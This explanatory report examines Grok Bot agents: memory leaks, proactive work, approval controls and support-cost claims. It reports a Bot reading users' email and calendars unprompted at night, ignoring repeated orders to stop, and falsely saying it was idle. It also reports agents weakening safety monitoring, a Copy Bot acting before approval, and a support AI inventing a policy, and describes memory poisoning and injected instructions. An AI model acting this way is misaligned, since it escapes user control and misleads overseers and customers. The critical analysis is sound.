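Most of the misuse disappeared when each note named the owner of the login. In 305 pairs of runs that differed only in this respect, the count fell from 92 to 1. For Grok 4.7, a short label at the end of the note was enough. When the memory had contained no errors, adding the names slightly reduced the number of tasks models completed, by three to five. A note that named the wrong owner brought much of the misuse back, so the name has to come from a reliable record of who signed in.

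These figures don't measure how often Grok Bot would make this mistake, because So and colleagues tested models in a simulated environment and designed the second experiment to be risky. SpaceXSI also tells users to keep logins in Vault instead of a Bot's memory, and a Team Bot keeps separate notes about each member. The study is still a good reason to keep passwords out of the Bot's files and to label every key with its owner and purpose.

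The study doesn't cover shared logins, because the Manager has agreed to lend the account. But a Bot with permission to use Dev's login still has to judge whether Lena should be able to make a particular change with it, since Dev may never have considered that change when agreeing to share the account.

### Leaks between colleagues

A Google employee was working on a poster and had saved it in the team's folder. When someone in the chat asked how it was going, the employee said it was looking good. The agent then posted a link to the poster, which wasn't ready and which the employee hadn't wanted anyone to see yet.

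The agent had permission to open that file, but it didn't understand, as most colleagues would, that a file in a shared folder may still be private for now. The Grants Bot could make the same mistake in a Slack channel with a half-finished application that Maria had given it as an example.

Interviewees in the Google study worried even more about memory. Some teams used one agent, with one memory, in several chats, and one person feared that what it learned among 20 people would reach a chat with 1,500. Some people moved sensitive conversations about hiring to places where the agent couldn't read them, but this deprived the agent of the context that a shared memory is supposed to provide.

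Google's developers had already blocked one way private information could leak by preventing the agent from using private conversations in group chats. Some users then found the agent less helpful. One compared it with a good project manager, who can act on something a colleague said in confidence without repeating it to the group. That kind of discretion is difficult for software, and another interviewee said that even the engineers didn't always know what they could share.

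SpaceXSI has set different privacy rules for Team Bots and users' own Bots. A Team Bot shares what it learns about working with Lena only with her. But a user's own Bot can draw on their private chat when it answers in a group chat, and the documentation advises users to tell the Bot what to leave out. People forget to do this, particularly when they mentioned the information weeks earlier.

Researchers know some ways to prevent the more mechanical leaks. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment with invented users in which an agent searched everyone's memories together and disclosed one person's notes to another. The experimenters could prevent this by giving each user a separate store, filtering notes by owner, or checking ownership again before the agent saw the result. Grok Bot's separate memory for each member sounds like the first method,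 but outsiders can't verify how well it works.

Even good test results would settle only part of the matter. *Who Remembers What?* (2026), a study of shared memory that also used invented users, found little leakage but still warned against using such a system without access controls and a privacy review. It recommends that people consent before a system shares what it learned from them, and be able to inspect and delete that information. Grok Bot's approval step protects the team from bad information, but Dev's approval isn't consent from Lena, whose conversation the information came from.

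### When everyone gets the wrong answer

A false memory in a Team Bot can mislead the whole office, not just one person as with a personal Bot, and people may believe the Bot more readily because a colleague maintains it.

Often the false information is just old. Google's agent treated every file in a shared folder as equally current and confidently quoted outdated or speculative notes. Once, it compared different versions of documents and left comments wherever they differed, as if the older ones contained errors. Developers lost time the next morning dealing with a pile of notifications. Maria's past applications could cause the same problem, since each contains visitor numbers that were correct when she wrote it. She could put the year in every file name and tell the Bot which document has the latest figures.

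Information can also be wrong because somebody planted it. According to the survey of memory security, planted information can spread from one agent to others through messages, shared memory and shared files. In one experiment the survey describes, some agents with harmful instructions passed them on through files after the researchers switched off the memory feature.

This matters for Team Bots because the approval step covers what a Bot learns from members, but not necessarily a document that someone posts in a Slack channel and asks the Bot to use. Auto-review may not help either. According to the administrator guide, Team Bots run without it in chats where nobody can answer a request for approval, unless an administrator on the Enterprise plan has made it compulsory. A company on the smaller plan should therefore be careful about giving a Team Bot in a busy channel a key that can change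 or delete records.

### The alternative in Slack

Slack has its own assistant, Slackbot, which people can also tag in a channel to sum up a discussion or suggest next steps. Slack promises that Slackbot shows users only what they can already access. Slack's owner, Salesforce, advertises Slackbot in *Bring AI to every employee, without the token meter* as a teammate for everyone that spares companies from counting tokens, whereas Grok Bot's users have to watch their allowance.

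The difference in access probably matters more than the difference in price. If Omar asked Slackbot about the chief curator's salary, it should find nothing, because Omar can't open the budget. The Grants Bot would have the budget if Maria had uploaded it. But the Grants Bot can also use Maria's key to search the foundation database for Omar, which Slackbot couldn't do if he had no access to it. A team that wants to share an expert's tools and files with its members has good reason to choose a Team Bot, if someone like Maria has time to check what is in it.

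## How a Bot starts work without being asked

At the top of its launch post, SpaceXSI promises Bots that "take on work without being asked". A few lines later, it claims only that the Bots recognise work that needs doing and "offer to take it on", which means a person can refuse.

A Bot could work unprompted for Lena, the museum fundraiser, in several ways. In November, it might still be running a routine she set up in September and has half forgotten, which checks foundations' deadlines every Monday. Her primary Bot might notice that she promised a foundation some visitor figures and never sent them, and offer to draft the email. Or a Bot might look through her inbox at two in the morning without asking her first or telling her afterwards.

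Grok Bot does all of these. SpaceXSI advertises the routines and the offers, but the night-time reading became public only when a security company reported it in November.

### Routines

When a Bot runs a routine, it acts on consent Lena gave earlier. According to SpaceXSI's *Skills and routines*, a routine can also start in response to an event, such as a Slack message with a certain phrase, an email to the Bot's own address or an alert from a tool that tracks software errors.

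In one of the company's sample instructions, the Bot watches a Slack channel for customers' urgent problems. When a message there contains a link to a support ticket and the phrase "needs repro", the Bot tries to reproduce the fault on a test system and reports to the user in their own chat. It may not reply in Slack without approval.

Colleagues can also start a Bot this way. The opening page of the documentation describes a Bot that watches Slack for the user's name, starts on whatever a colleague asks for, and shows the user a draft before it replies. If Omar asks Lena for two paragraphs about the school programme, her Bot could have them ready before she reads his message.

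Lena agreed to the procedure, but she hasn't seen the message that starts it. A trigger on every message in a busy channel would start the Bot on things she never had in mind, and SpaceXSI warns that such a trigger could use up a week's allowance in a day. The company advises people to automate preparation first, so that the Bot drafts or recommends and a person still sends, buys or deletes. The Test button also needs some care, because a test run does real work.

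Grok Bot partly guards against forgotten routines. If someone has been away for a long time, it may ask whether to keep their routines going and pause them if it gets no answer. The app keeps a record of only the latest 20 runs of each routine, which covers less than two hours if the routine runs every five minutes, the shortest interval allowed.

### Offers from the primary Bot

TMTPost reports that the primary Bot makes most of the offers to help. It bases them on the user's goals and priorities, approaching deadlines and past discussions. It starts work once the user agrees, but sensitive steps can still need separate approval.

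Once the user agrees, the primary Bot can pass parts of the job to the user's other Bots. This coordinating role seems to have come partly from users. In its design essay, SpaceXAI says that some people with several Bots made one of them a "Chief of Staff" so they could direct only that Bot and stop checking on each specialist.

According to SpaceXAI, a Team Bot can't be anyone's primary Bot. That makes sense, since a shared Bot would have to choose whose unfinished work to follow up on. But TMTPost describes Team Bots following a group discussion and offering, without being asked, to take on a task that comes up in it.

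An offer is less harmless than it sounds. The Bot waits for the user to agree before acting on it, but it must already have read Lena's email to know that she forgot to send the visitor figures.

### Reading that nobody requested

On November 17 the security company NewCore reported that two employees' Bots had made 31 requests over five days for data in their calendars, email, Slack and GitHub. Neither employee had asked for this. Some requests came while the laptop was shut or late at night while the employee slept, according to Le Fil IA's *Le bot Grok a mené des actions non autorisées* (2026), a machine-written French summary of an Ars Technica article.

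One employee told the Bot four times to stop acting on its own initiative. The Bot agreed, but the requests continued. When the employee asked whether it had accessed anything, it checked twice and said it had been idle on the night in question.

Ubergizmo's *A Bug Or A Feature?* (2026) explains that the software starts a cycle by itself in which the Bot reviews its context, decides what to do and can use connected apps under the user's identity. The cycle leaves no record in the chat. NewCore researcher Ido Hoorvitch regards the cycle as part of the product's design, so there is no ordinary bug to fix.

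That probably explains the Bot's odd answers. If the software starts the cycles, the model can't stop them by promising to in a chat, and it won't find any sign of them in the chat history. The Bot also seems to have misunderstood the order. It replied that it would stop suggesting recurring checks, as though the employee had turned down a routine.

NewCore sells a gateway that sits between AI agents and the accounts they use, so it stands to gain when companies worry about this. Its sample was also tiny, and 31 requests is only about three per person per day. SpaceXSI didn't respond to requests for comment. But eight days after NewCore wrote to SpaceXSI's support team, the company added a switch for the check-ins, which is fairly good evidence that they happen.

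The reports describe the Bot reading, and Ubergizmo adds that it asks for permission before it changes anything in an app. The phrase "unapproved actions" in Ubergizmo's headline therefore makes the behaviour sound worse than it was. Reading still carries some risk, because a Bot that goes through an inbox at night may open an email with hidden instructions in it while nobody is watching what it does next.

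During set-up, Grok Bot tells users that it keeps working while they are away and interacts with connected apps, but this message soon scrolls out of sight and includes no request for consent. The documentation mentioned automatic check-ins but not that they used those apps.

The new "proactive messages" switch is on by default, and team administrators can turn it off. The name is unfortunate, because someone who wants to stop a Bot from reading email at night wouldn't think to look for a setting about messages. The switch is also missing from the administrator guide, which SpaceXAI last updated on November 12, the day the switch seems to have launched. Ubergizmo mentions no equivalent for individual subscribers, who have no team administrator. Their surest protection is to disconnect any app their Bots don't need.

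### The product-launch example

SpaceXSI's main example of unprompted help is a hypothetical product launch. In TMTPost's retelling, a Bot finds that new customer research doesn't fit the message the team is considering, and says so in the team's discussion. After the team settles on a direction, the Bot coordinates other Bots, which revise the marketing material together.

A picture in the launch post shows a Slack channel for a headphone launch. Suppose that team wants its adverts to open with battery life, and then a report arrives showing that most customers who returned a pair complained that it hurt their ears. To act on this unprompted, the Bot needs access to both the report and the draft adverts, and it has to notice the connection even though neither document mentions the other. This would be useful because the person who reads reports on returns often doesn't write the adverts.

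The Bot might say that the research supports emphasising comfort over battery life and offer to prepare new concepts. It might also be wrong, for example if the complaints are about last year's model, which had a different headband. A marketing manager who knows this can dismiss the warning in seconds, as long as the Bot has linked to the report and quoted the advert line it suggests changing.

The people on the team choose the direction. If they choose comfort, the Bot can ask a second Bot for new headlines and a third for new pictures. Somebody still needs to approve the adverts before they go out, because the team will have agreed only to a direction and won't yet have seen a headline.

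The caption of the picture in the post describes a Research Bot that asks marketing to work feedback into the ad concepts and brings in a Copy Bot. The Copy Bot writes a first version, and a person named Kenny thanks it. The Copy Bot seems to start before anyone agrees, since the caption doesn't mention any agreement. Many teams wouldn't mind, because they can throw a draft away, but this is closer to taking on work than to offering to do it.

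### When the work becomes visible

In September, before the offers existed, SpaceXAI published its reasoning about what users should see. According to SpaceXAI, the designers first considered three animated dots, but a stuck Bot looked the same as a busy one. They then tried a short description of the current step, but this only made people ask for all the other steps too. The company's research with users suggested that what they mainly needed was reassurance that the Bot hadn't stopped or gone wrong.

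The Bot's picture moves differently when the Bot is working, waiting or in need of help. Users can point at the picture to see the current step.

The designers had a similar problem with the Bot's computer. They tried showing it in a floating window, beside the chat, in a pop-up and on the full screen, and found that making it more prominent encouraged people to supervise it. In the final version, an icon turns purple while the computer is active. The user can open a side panel to watch, or take over the full screen when the Bot needs help. The designers also rejected dashboards and assignment boards because each gave the user more to coordinate.

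This is sensible for a job that someone has handed over. Lena would save little time by having her Bot fill in a budget if she had to watch it work. According to the essay, more work will also begin "without the user being present at all". If Lena is asleep when her Bot starts, she won't see the purple icon, so she will need a record in the morning.

When a routine runs, the chat shows what ran and lets the user review the result. The check-ins that NewCore found had no such entry. A line such as "Looked at your calendar and email, nothing to report" would be easy to add. With several a day, people would soon stop reading them, but could still go back to them when they had a reason to.

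### How Auto-review decides

Auto-review checks each action just before the Bot takes it, whether that is running a command, using a connected app or clicking something on its computer. According to SpaceXSI's *Approvals, security, and privacy*, the Bot then takes most actions without asking the user.

Suppose Lena accepts the offer to send the visitor figures, and her Bot decides to share a Google Drive folder with the foundation. Auto-review takes into account what Lena has asked for in her own messages. If the foundation asks for the whole folder in its email, that doesn't count as a request from her, and neither would an instruction hidden on a web page. This safeguard is important for unprompted work because much of it begins with something another person wrote.

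Lena can also write rules in plain words. She describes one action, such as sending an external email, and chooses between two settings:

- **Ask first** always stops a matching action and waits for her.
- **Allow automatically** lets a matching action go ahead, unless Auto-review finds some other reason to stop it.

If an action matches both kinds of rule, the Ask first rule applies. Built-in safety checks apply regardless of the rules. SpaceXSI recommends short, narrow rules and warns against rules like "allow everything in the browser".

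When Auto-review or a rule stops the Bot, a card appears in the chat with the proposed action and its details. For the Drive folder, the card might include a warning that the action shares data outside the chat. Lena can normally allow the action once, always allow it, or deny it. A denial lasts only until she sends another message, so she needs an Ask first rule for a lasting ban.

"Always allow" saves a new rule that lets similar actions run on their own. If Lena presses it with one folder in mind, the rule could presumably also cover a folder that a Bot decides to share next month during a job she didn't start. SpaceXAI advises members to prefer "Allow once" for anything that touches accounts, money or shared resources.

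A payment card saved in Vault also fills in at checkout without a separate approval each time, though people might expect to be asked. A user who wants to approve every payment can avoid this by not saving the card.

SpaceXSI treats background work more strictly than work the user has just requested. If Lena asks in the chat for an email from the Bot's own address, the Bot sends it once Auto-review or Lena allows it. If a routine or an incoming message leads the Bot to write an email, it stays a draft until she presses Send. Incoming mail can't start any work unless she has set up a routine for it.

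An unanswered card has no time limit if it follows from Lena's own message, but one that comes from background work expires after 30 minutes, and the Bot doesn't take the action. This is safe, but it can defeat the purpose of working in the background. If a Bot finds an unsent application at 2 a.m. and needs permission to submit it, the card expires at 2:30. Lena sees it at 9 a.m. and has to tell the Bot to try again, but the application deadline may have passed by then.

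Auto-review is an AI model and can misjudge an action, so SpaceXSI tells users to also limit what their Bots can access. If a user turns Auto-review off, the Bot acts without any of these checks, and the user's own rules have no effect until they turn it on again.

### Who can approve a Team Bot's actions?

In a Slack thread, only the person who asked for the work can answer a Team Bot's card. In a group chat, only the person whose message the Bot is answering can do so, and the card doesn't include "Always allow". Omar can't approve something Lena requested in either place.

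Approvals work less well when nobody requested the work. Team Bots run without Auto-review in some chats because nobody there can answer an approval. The administrator guide doesn't define these chats, but a channel where a Bot has started work by itself seems a likely example.

This default seems backwards. If nobody is available to approve a risky action, the Bot should skip it, as a personal Bot does when a background card expires.

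Companies can close the gap with the Enforce Auto-review setting, which also stops members from turning Auto-review off. The setting is available only on the Enterprise plan, and an administrator has to turn it on. Auto-review itself is on by default for each user, so an administrator who sees it working in their own chats might reasonably assume that it covers the whole company.

Team-wide rules also depend on enforcement. Suppose the museum had an Enterprise plan and a rule that every Bot must ask before emailing a donor. If an administrator turned enforcement off, the rule would stop applying. An administrator can also lift enforcement for one group, whose members could then turn the check off for themselves. On the smaller Teams plan, the museum would have neither enforcement nor team-wide rules, so it would have to rely on each member's settings.

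### What Action Recording keeps

A company can use Action Recording to see what its Bots did unsupervised. It logs each tool call, including calls to connected apps, along with the outcome and whether Auto-review, a member or the company's own security software allowed or refused the call. It also logs commands, page visits, file transfers, routine runs, the messages a Bot sent and the work it handed to other agents.

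The log keeps the title and address of a web page, but leaves out any search terms or passwords in the address. For a session on the Bot's computer, it keeps the length and the number of actions and screenshots, but not the screenshots themselves or what the Bot typed. It doesn't keep message text or file paths.

If recording had been on, the museum could probably have confirmed that Lena's Bot used her email account at two in the morning. The log wouldn't have shown which emails the Bot read, and someone would have had to compare the times with Lena's chats to work out whether she had asked the Bot to use her account.

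Action Recording is off by default and, like enforcement, is available only on the Enterprise plan. The events don't appear on the ordinary audit page, so the company has to send them to its own collector. An administrator who turns recording on after an incident can't use it to investigate that incident. Users on smaller plans have only the chat and the run history of their routines, which is why the missing chat entries matter so much.

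### What studies of unprompted help found

SpaceXSI doesn't appear to have published how many of its Bots' offers people accept. Two studies of programmers give some idea of what to expect.

*Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2026) followed 15 developers for five days of their normal work. An assistant in their programming software made 229 unprompted suggestions for improving their code. Developers engaged with 52% of the suggestions that came just after they had saved a finished set of changes, but dismissed 62% of those that interrupted them just after they had declined an edit.

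Developers also interpreted well-timed suggestions faster, taking about 45 seconds compared with 101 seconds for help they had requested. This may be surprising, since people who ask for help already know what it is about. However, the study had only 15 participants, and developers who engaged with a suggestion did not necessarily use it.

In *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025), Pu, Lazaro and colleagues had 18 people try three versions of a programming assistant. The first responded only to requests, the second could also start conversations, and the third also showed where it was and what it was working on. People worked more efficiently when the assistant could start conversations, but it disrupted their work, and they felt less in control and understood the code less well. Showing the assistant's location and activity reduced the disruption.

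These results support the use of moving pictures in Grok Bot and suggest that a primary Bot should wait for natural breaks to make its offers. Lena would probably welcome a reminder about the visitor figures just after she submits an application, but resent it halfway through a difficult paragraph. A Bot with access to her calendar and files may have some idea which she is doing.

They are weaker evidence about whether the offers are good. A code suggestion concerns something already on the programmer's screen, and the programmer can often test it at once. But an offer to change a marketing message may be based on five documents that nobody in the discussion has open.

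### Is an offer worth the interruption?

Suppose Lena's primary Bot makes five offers a day. Each takes her a minute to read and judge, and each one she accepts saves her ten minutes. She comes out five minutes ahead each day if she accepts one a day, but only breaks even if she accepts one every two days. If the interruptions also break her concentration at that lower rate, she ends up worse off.

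Catching dropped work can save much more than ten minutes, though. If the foundation turns the museum down because the visitor figures never arrived, a reminder would have been worth a year of minor interruptions. Bots are well suited to this because they don't get tired of comparing what people promised with what they sent. The best offers are therefore likely to concern a definite commitment with a date. An offer to improve a document that nobody has complained about is much less useful. The Google agent was also meant to help developers, but it left them a pile of notifications about old documents.

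A Bot that starts more work will also request more approvals, and people who have approved thirty harmless actions are likely to pay less attention to the next. They may press "Always allow" just to stop the approval cards. It would help if the Bot showed fewer, better-chosen cards and offered to prepare drafts, which a person can judge as a whole instead of approving each step.

It can also be unclear who is responsible for a mistake when a Bot suggests the task. Suppose Lena's Bot asks, "Shall I send the foundation the figures you promised?" She says yes, and it sends last year's figures. The museum will probably hold her responsible, since she agreed and the email came from her account. But the Bot chose the task and the file, and she spent five seconds approving it. A better offer would have named the file and the year.

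When a user answers with a short yes, the Bot also has to judge how much the user has approved. ABC News reported in October 2026 that OpenAI's agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring in two cases.

In a team, it may not even be clear who can accept a Bot's offer. If the Bot in the headphone channel offers to rewrite the adverts and a junior designer replies with a thumbs-up, it may not be clear whether marketing has approved the change. Grok Bot sends its approval cards to the person who asked for the work, but that doesn't help when the Bot suggested the work itself. A team that wants this kind of help should name someone who can accept a Team Bot's offers, ideally the Bot's owner or a Manager, and tell everyone else not to reply to them.

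## Customer support at SpaceXSI and Cursor

In the summer of 2026, SpaceXSI started using Grok Bot for its own customer support. It described the results in a post dated September 22, so they concern the beta. Team Bots launched six days after the post, and version 1.0 followed in November.

The post describes the company's own use of Grok Bot, not an outside customer's. Cursor joined the company on August 14, the two support teams began to merge, and the merged team used the Bot. The company that sells Grok Bot therefore also ran the support operation, chose what to measure and published the figures.

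According to the post, the merged team received 175% more support tickets but hired nobody. SpaceXSI says it "might have hired 200 additional people otherwise". It also says the Bot has resolved tickets for as little as $0.20 to $0.30 each, while traditional AI support tools charge $1 to $4.

### From internal notes to replies

Staff first connected the Bot to a few systems, including Plain, where the team handles tickets, and Linear, where it tracks bugs and other issues. A support Bot needs both because the right answer to a customer often depends on whether the engineers already know about a bug.

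Suppose a customer, Priya, has paid for the Ultra plan, but her app still shows Premium. The Bot can read her message in Plain and find an entry in Linear about a delay in updating plans. Without access to Linear, it might tell her to check her payment card.

At this stage the Bot had to act as though it were responsible for the ticket, but it could write only internal notes, which customers don't see. A person also had to approve every action that changed something, such as adding a note or marking a ticket as solved. In Priya's case, the Bot might note that she had run into the known delay and that it would ask her to wait an hour. A support worker could compare the note with the reply they would have sent.

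This is a sensible way to start, since a bad note doesn't harm Priya. But it probably saves very little time, because the support worker still has to work out the right answer to judge the Bot's. The Bot saves much more time only when people stop checking every ticket, so it matters a lot how the company decides that the Bot is ready.

As the results became more reliable, SpaceXSI added traces and evaluations to every run. A trace is a step-by-step record of what an agent did, and an evaluation tests the result against a standard, such as the company's refund rules. If the Bot told Priya to buy the Ultra plan again, the trace might show that it had never searched Linear. Staff could then tell the Bot to look for known faults before giving advice about payments, then try the same ticket again.

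Evaluations catch only the kinds of mistake that somebody thought to test for. A team that had never seen the Bot invent a discount might not test for that. This is a good reason for people to keep reading a sample of tickets after they stop reading all of them.

SpaceXSI says the Bot's duties then grew to include helping staff understand and improve the whole support operation, as well as resolving individual tickets. By October, the team had a Support Bot that handled communication with customers, according to *Using Grok Bot to detect and respond to incidents* (Bowie and Hopkinson, 2026).

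The Bot now seems to answer and resolve at least some ordinary tickets alone. The company has built two more Bots for the replies that go to many customers at once after an outage, but people still approve those replies. *Building an accounting team with Grok Bot* (Bains, Smerdon and Jenks, 2026) describes a separate Billing Support Bot, which appears under a human manager on the accounting department's organisation chart. The department's Bots bring in a person when a case needs judgement or approval.

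That division of work is reasonable. If the Bot gives Priya the wrong waiting time, she'll be annoyed for an afternoon, but a person will have much more to fix if it sends a wrong answer to a thousand people or refunds the wrong account.

### The login rule that didn't exist

Cursor already knew that one wrong answer from a support AI could do a lot of damage. In April 2025, more than a year before Grok Bot, some of its customers found that Cursor logged them out whenever they switched to another computer. One of them wrote to customer support, and the support AI, "Sam", replied by email that Cursor allowed "one device per subscription as a core security feature", eWeek reported.

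Cursor had no such rule, and Sam was an AI. The customer posted the answer on Reddit, where other users took it as official confirmation that the policy had changed. Many programmers work on several machines, so a limit of one would have made Cursor much less useful to them. dev.ua reports that several users publicly cancelled their subscriptions before a Cursor representative corrected the answer three hours later. Fortune described the result as a wave of cancellations. Michael Truell, one of Cursor's founders, later apologised.

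People understandably believed Sam, since the false rule explained exactly what they had noticed and came from the company itself. Plausible guesses by an AI are especially risky in support because a customer has no independent way to check a company's policy, whereas a programmer can run bad code and see that it fails.

The early stages of the Grok Bot rollout would probably have stopped this mistake. Sam's explanation would have appeared as an internal note, and a support worker would have known that the rule didn't exist or would have asked someone. The later stages offer less protection. A trace could have shown staff that Sam had never opened a document containing the rule, but only after the customer had received the email. To stop the email in time, the team would have needed an automatic test that held back any unsourced statement about policy.

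New problems are probably the hardest for a support AI. When the logouts began, Cursor's help pages and old tickets may have contained nothing about them, so Sam had to explain a symptom without knowing its cause. A person in that position can say "I don't know, let me ask the engineers." A Bot with access to Linear can look for the cause there, which is an improvement, but the engineers first have to notice the fault and write it down.

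This is one incident with an older system, and AI models have improved a great deal since April 2025, so it isn't a basis for estimating how often Grok Bot invents things. The incident does show that counting tickets can hide the harm an error causes, since Sam's email was only one reply to one ticket.

A stranger can also deliberately mislead a support Bot by hiding instructions in a ticket, as easily as in a CV. eesel AI's *Grok Bot explained* contrasts Grok Bot's saved login on a shared computer with a limited access token, which lets an AI handle one ticket at a time and leaves a log of every action. eesel AI sells a competing support product, so it has an interest in the comparison, but the concern is fair because a misled Bot could disclose far more with a login that opens every ticket than with access to Priya's ticket alone.

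### The 200 people SpaceXSI didn't hire

After a 175% rise, a team gets 2.75 times as many tickets as before. If staff numbers had to rise at the same rate, adding 200 people would imply a team of about 114 before the rise (200 divided by 1.75) and 314 after it.

SpaceXSI's summary of the results doesn't give the size of the team, which would be the easiest way to check the claim. A team of 114 would be large but possible, since Cursor had more than 300 employees in total in December 2025 and the merged team also includes SpaceXSI's own support staff. If the team had 60 people, the same rate of growth would have required only 105 new people, so 200 would be an overestimate.

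Work also grows more slowly than ticket numbers when many of the new tickets are alike. The rise came as SpaceXSI launched a new product, and new users tend to ask the same questions about plans and sign-ins. Bowie and Hopkinson point out that during an outage, hundreds or thousands of customers may be waiting for an answer about one fault. A human team would answer many of these tickets with a prepared reply, so it wouldn't need 2.75 times as many people.

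According to the post, the "new combined team" has seen the 175% increase, but the baseline could be either Cursor's team alone or both teams together. Suppose Cursor's team used to get 1,000 tickets a week and SpaceXSI's team 600. If the baseline is Cursor's team, the merger alone looks like a 60% increase, even though the people who used to answer the other 600 tickets joined the combined team too. If the baseline is both teams, the whole 175% is extra work.

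Real growth certainly played some part. *Grok Bot is growing fast* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the product had 800,000 paid weekly users in October, twice as many as in September. That many customers generate a lot of tickets whatever the baseline.

The dates are a bigger problem for the claim, because the post on September 22 came only 39 days after the merger on August 14. Almost no company could recruit and train 200 support workers in that time, so even without Grok Bot, SpaceXSI would probably have had few of them at work by then. Its customers would have waited longer for answers instead. The best evidence that the Bot took the place of new staff would be waiting times that stayed the same or fell while tickets rose, but the headline figures don't include waiting times.

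Cursor may also have automated much of its support already, though probably for its own staff rather than for customers. Nolan (2025), in *Cursor developed an internal AI help desk*, reported that Truell said in December 2025 that AI had automated roughly 80% of the company's employee support tickets. Another copy of the article has the word "customer" in the same sentence, but the headline mentions employees in both copies.

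If Truell did mean customers, the claim about 200 people looks different. People would have been handling 20 of every 100 tickets on Cursor's side. If those 100 tickets become 275 and the number of staff stays the same, people can still handle about 20, so the automated share has to rise from 80% to about 93%. That would be a good result, but Grok Bot would have added only 13 points to the 80% that the earlier AI already handled.

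The post supports the claim that a merged support team got through its first weeks, during fast growth, without new staff. The figure of 200 is SpaceXSI's guess about what it would have done otherwise, which is why the word "might" in its sentence matters.

### What a resolved ticket costs

In a simple price comparison, 10,000 resolved tickets would cost $2,000 to $3,000 with Grok Bot at its best and $10,000 to $40,000 with the other tools, a saving of $7,000 to $38,000.

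But SpaceXSI compares its lowest cost with other companies' ordinary prices. It says it has resolved tickets for "as low as" $0.20 to $0.30 after minor optimisations, but a buyer can't tell from this what an average ticket costs. A simple question about a password may need one search and a short reply. Priya's problem needs a search in two systems, and for a report of a crash the Bot may have to read a long log file and exchange several messages with the customer.

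The price also leaves out the time people spend on the tickets. Suppose a support worker costs $30 an hour, or $0.50 a minute, and takes two minutes to check a reply. The table shows what this adds to the cost of 10,000 tickets.

| How the team works | Cost of 10,000 resolutions |
|---|---|
| Grok Bot at $0.20 to $0.30, with no checks | $2,000 to $3,000 |
| The same, with a person checking one reply in ten | $3,000 to $4,000 |
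| The same, with a person checking every reply | $12,000 to $13,000 |
| Other AI tools at $1 to $4, with no checks | $10,000 to $40,000 |

Other tools also need checks, so the last row isn't their full cost. Still, when a person checks every reply, the checking costs about four times as much as the Bot. In the first stage of SpaceXSI's rollout, a person approved every write action, so the company must have spent more than $0.30 per resolved ticket, including wages.

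With a flat fee per resolution, the customer also pays nothing for failed attempts, as long as the vendor counts resolutions honestly. Grok Bot charges for usage, so the customer pays whether or not it resolves the ticket. If the Bot attempts 10,000 tickets at $0.25 each and resolves 6,000, the bill is $2,500, or about $0.42 per resolution.

The other 4,000 tickets go to people. If each takes ten minutes, or $5 of a worker's time, they cost $20,000, and the total comes to $22,500. If a competing tool charges $1 per resolution but resolves 7,000 tickets, it costs $7,000, plus $15,000 for the 3,000 left over, or $22,000 in total. The competing tool would be slightly cheaper overall despite its much higher price. A buyer should care more about how many tickets a Bot really resolves than about whether each costs $0.25 or $1.

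Several other costs may be missing from SpaceXSI's figure:

- the subscriptions that include the usage, and any extra usage beyond the allowance
- the time staff spent connecting the systems, reading traces and writing evaluations
- the subscriptions for Plain and Linear
- refunds and lost customers after wrong answers

SpaceXSI's support team also had an advantage that a buyer won't have, because it works for the company that makes the Bot. If the Bot kept getting stuck in Plain, the team could presumably ask the developers to fix it, while an ordinary customer would have to open a ticket.

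It also isn't clear whether $0.20 to $0.30 is the price a customer would pay or SpaceXSI's own cost of running the Bot. Osmonbekov reports that Musk wrote on X on November 1 that the cost of serving Grok Bot "was unsustainably high relative to revenue". Musk was replying to a user whose allowance had run out four days early. If the company was charging less than the Bot cost to run, customers could get cheap support at first but might later face higher prices or smaller allowances.

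Even internal use of the Bot costs SpaceXSI potential rental income, because it could have rented out the computing power that the Bot uses to answer Priya. The company rents data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google, and Musk says others are eager for more.

The post compares Grok Bot with hiring more people when it discusses staff, but with buying another AI tool when it discusses price. A customer can't add the staff and price savings together, because a company that bought another tool would also have needed fewer new people.

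The staffing claim is the hardest to check, and it would account for most of the savings. If 200 support workers would have cost $50,000 a year each, not hiring them would save $10 million a year. SpaceXSI would need to resolve about 2.6 million tickets a year to save as much on software, even at the widest gap of $3.80 per ticket.

### Did customers get the help they needed?

SpaceXSI's figures cover only volume, staff and price, not how customers fared. A support team could cut its costs by closing tickets without solving customers' problems, and these figures can't rule that out.

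Customer satisfaction is the most familiar measure. Many companies track it with a short survey when they close a ticket. The answers are imperfect because angry and delighted customers may be more likely to reply than others, but a sharp fall in scores after the Bot took over would be a bad sign.

The number of reopened tickets would help too. If the Bot tells Priya to wait an hour and her plan is still wrong the next day, she may write again. The company may then count two resolved tickets, even though it has solved at most one problem. Bad answers could also push up the 175% figure by leading customers to open new tickets. Some customers give up without writing back, and in the statistics they look the same as satisfied ones.

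To find the error rate, experienced staff would have to check a random sample of the Bot's replies against the facts. Even a low rate can be expensive. At 1%, 10,000 replies would include 100 wrong answers. If one customer who pays $20 a month leaves a year early because of a wrong answer, the company loses $240 in revenue. That equals the saving on 320 tickets if Grok Bot costs $0.25 per ticket and the alternative costs $1.

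SpaceXSI would also need to say what share of tickets the Bot resolved without a person, and to define this carefully. One user's log shows why. VelvetShark gave Grok Bot 67 real jobs over five days and recorded each result:

| Result | Jobs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Finished without help | 40 | 60% |
| Finished after help | 14 | 21% |
| Partly finished | 5 | 7% |
| Failed or cancelled | 8 | 12% |

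The user gave no help on 50 of the jobs, but Grok Bot finished only 40 of those. Counting every job done without help as a success would raise the reported success rate from 60% to 75%. The user said that most of the work had moved to Grok Bot but most of the "babysitting" remained.

These were one person's general jobs, not support tickets, so a support Bot could do much better or worse. Support questions repeat more often, which should help. But a customer may not realize that a confident answer is wrong, whereas the person who gave VelvetShark's Bot its jobs knew when one had gone wrong.

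A comparison group would provide better evidence than any of these measures alone. SpaceXSI could have randomly assigned half of new tickets to the Bot and the other half to people, or to the AI system it used before, and compared the cost, the waiting time and the share of customers who had to write again. Random assignment matters because the Bot would do well if it were given the easy tickets. With thousands of new tickets arriving, the test would have taken a few weeks at most.

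### What happened at other companies

The best-known study of AI in customer support, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), did have a comparison group. It followed about 5,000 support workers at a large software company. The company gave them an AI assistant at different times, so the study could compare workers who had it with those still waiting. The assistant suggested replies during a chat, and the worker decided whether to use them.

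Workers with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. The least skilled and least experienced gained about 30%. The most experienced became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell a little. The researchers think the assistant passed on some of what the best workers did, so beginners had the most to learn from it.

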